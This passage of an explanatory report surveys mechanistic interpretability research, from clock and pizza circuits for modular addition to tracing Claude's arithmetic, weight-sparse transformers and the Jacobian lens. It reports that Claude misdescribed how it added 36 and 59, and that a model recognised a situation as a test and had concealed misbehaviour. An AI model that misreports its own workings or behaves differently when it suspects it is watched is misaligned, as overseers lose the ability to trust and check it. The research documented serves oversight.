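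| Places per step | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Next number | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

If the five circles count equally, no wrong answer gets a total above 2.6. (In the real network, some circles count somewhat more than others.)

Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Its weights and internal activity repeated at regular intervals that matched the five circles. Its middle layer contained the sums of cosines and sines, and its last layer used them as the formulas require. Removing the five circles from the network made its answers no better than guesses, while removing everything at other intervals improved them slightly. A formula with only the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores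 with the formula's reduced the error.

The last two tests are much stronger evidence than the search for a Donkey Kong transistor, in which Jonas and Kording removed a part and saw what stopped working. Nanda and colleagues used a specific account of what the parts computed to predict which ones the network could do without.

Because they knew the method, the researchers could also follow its development during training. The circles grew gradually while the network was still answering from memory. The sudden improvement came later, after training had built the method and while it was removing the memorised answers. Someone who checked only the network's answers would have seen no improvement for thousands of rounds and then a jump.

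This network computes one of the simplest functions in the report so far, but its process is stranger than Heron's or Euclid's. We start at the top level of Marr's scheme, knowing that the network adds, and have to discover the steps.

### The same sums by a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another method. This method also starts with numbers on a circle, but the network then takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint usually lies inside the circle, where the toppings of a pizza would be.

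We can try this on the clock too. These are all the pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12, with the point halfway between them:

| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 o'clock | 1 |
| 12 and 2 | 1 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 11 and 3 | 1 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | none | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | 7 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 8 and 6 | 7 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 o'clock | 1 |

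All the halfway points lie on the line through 1 and 7. For pairs that add up to 3, they lie on the line through half past one and half past seven, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to compute which line the halfway point is nearest to.

The method fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. These networks also use several circles, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles got all the sums right.

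The two kinds of network differ in a small part of their design. The clock method has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A standard transformer can do this with *attention*, which uses the content of one token to set how much the network takes from another. The pizza method mainly needs to add numbers and ignore minus signs. Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant in one of their networks, so that it no longer depended on the tokens, and that network used the pizza method. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel or used non-circular arrangements.

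We can tell the two networks apart by their scores but not by their answers, since both add almost perfectly. A pizza network's scores favour the correct answer less strongly when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, because the point halfway between them is close to the centre. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula for only 75%. Response times can help distinguish two methods of multiplying in the same way.

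This finding supports both sides of the argument about training. The objective and the data were the same in each case, so a reader couldn't have used them to predict which method a network would learn. The architecture helps explain the difference, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect, but only because somebody had already looked inside the networks and found both methods.

The two methods may also count as one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether we count one or two depends on how much detail we think an algorithm includes, as with the two versions of Euclid's method.

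### How a commercial model adds 36 and 59

A language model does much more than add, so its parts are harder to separate. A single neuron (a small calculating unit) may respond to several unrelated things. To deal with this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The substitute has 30 million units called *features*. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". The researchers traced how the features affected one another for a particular input, then tested the result by strengthening or weakening the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

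When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers Austin. The tracing suggested that Claude first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, Claude answered Sacramento. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the two steps.

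To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits, and something like a memorised table takes it from 6 and 9 to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign of this method when they traced the calculation. They think Claude learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process that settles on whatever works. A person could also misdescribe how they added, but here the researchers could compare the explanation with the calculation inside the network.

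The same entry in the table, for numbers ending in 6 and 9, is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which is good evidence that it uses the table.

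Lindsey and colleagues also studied a task closer to making a decision. They described to Claude a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances. Inside the model, the symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the researchers hadn't mentioned. When they suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

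We would want this kind of explanation from a doctor, and the researchers got it without relying on Claude's own account. Other cases were less clear. For a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the features for one of the heart conditions behind this suggestion received only weak input from any of the symptoms.

### Training a network to be readable

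Another approach is to make the network easier to read from the start. In an ordinary network, almost every unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. A weight of zero means no connection, so each unit connects to only a few others.

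They tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do it with the rest of the network held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network couldn't compensate for its loss.

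One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. One indicates a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, copies the second signal from it, and chooses the matching mark. We could write the same procedure as a program of three or four lines.

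A second circuit determines whether the network closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. A programmer would count the open brackets. The network instead produces a signal at each opening bracket and averages it over all the tokens so far. If one of the first ten tokens is an opening bracket, the average is 0.1, and if two are, it is 0.2. When the average is high enough, the network closes the list with two brackets.

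This description implies that the method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the average for a short list with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the network did make the mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This example comes closest to predicting what a program will do by reading its code, because the researchers found the weakness by understanding the steps and then confirmed it by running the network.

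But Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study partly because the tasks looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. The researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have had some early success in training a sparse model to imitate the internal workings of an ordinary one, so that people could read the sparse model instead.

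*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each have a meaning that can be stated separately. This isn't true of ordinary models, including all the large commercial ones.

### Words a model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a different method, the Jacobian lens, to look for the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment. They calculate how a small change to the activity in one layer would affect the chance of each token appearing next or later in the text, then average this over a thousand texts. This links each token to a pattern of activity that tends to make the model use that token at some point. Researchers can then list the tokens whose patterns are strongest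 in the activity at any moment.

For example, they asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its answer contained only the count, but as it counted, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". "Halfway" and "done" weren't in the request either. In other tests, the lens showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code, or, through words such as "fake" and "fictional", that it had recognised a situation as a test. Removing the activity for these words sometimes led the model to behave badly in ways it had otherwise concealed.

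These patterns seem to affect what the model does as well as what it could report. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it did poorly on more complicated reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new patterns largely reversed the improvement.

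Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between what people are conscious of and everything else their brains do. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they point out that a transformer's parts don't closely match the brain's. Most of a model's features lie outside the part that the lens can read. Claude's method of adding may lie outside it too, which would fit its mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59, though the experiment on adding wasn't designed to test this.

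In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers believe it captures the underlying structure only approximately.

### How much do these accounts cover?

The account of modular addition covers nearly everything the network does, but researchers can explain very little of what a commercial language model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or their method had missed the planning. Their most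 consistent finding was that even simple answers involve an enormous number of interacting causes.

Most of the successful explanations also come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes. Many people now use models as agents, which are harder to study because they take a long series of actions and react to what they find. Researchers may have to apply a method that explains one token to thousands of tokens before they know why an agent made a mistake, such as buying the wrong train ticket.

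In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that people still don't understand how neural networks work and can't reliably control what they do. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They are unsure whether current methods can catch the most serious failures, such as a model deliberately deceiving its users, and they warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can make people overconfident.

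These limits matter most for verification. If researchers find a harmful plan inside a model, they have learned something important even if they understand little else about the model. But if they find nothing, the model may still have such a plan in a part they can't read. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing should reduce suspicion only modestly, because their method would be quite likely to miss the dangerous step.
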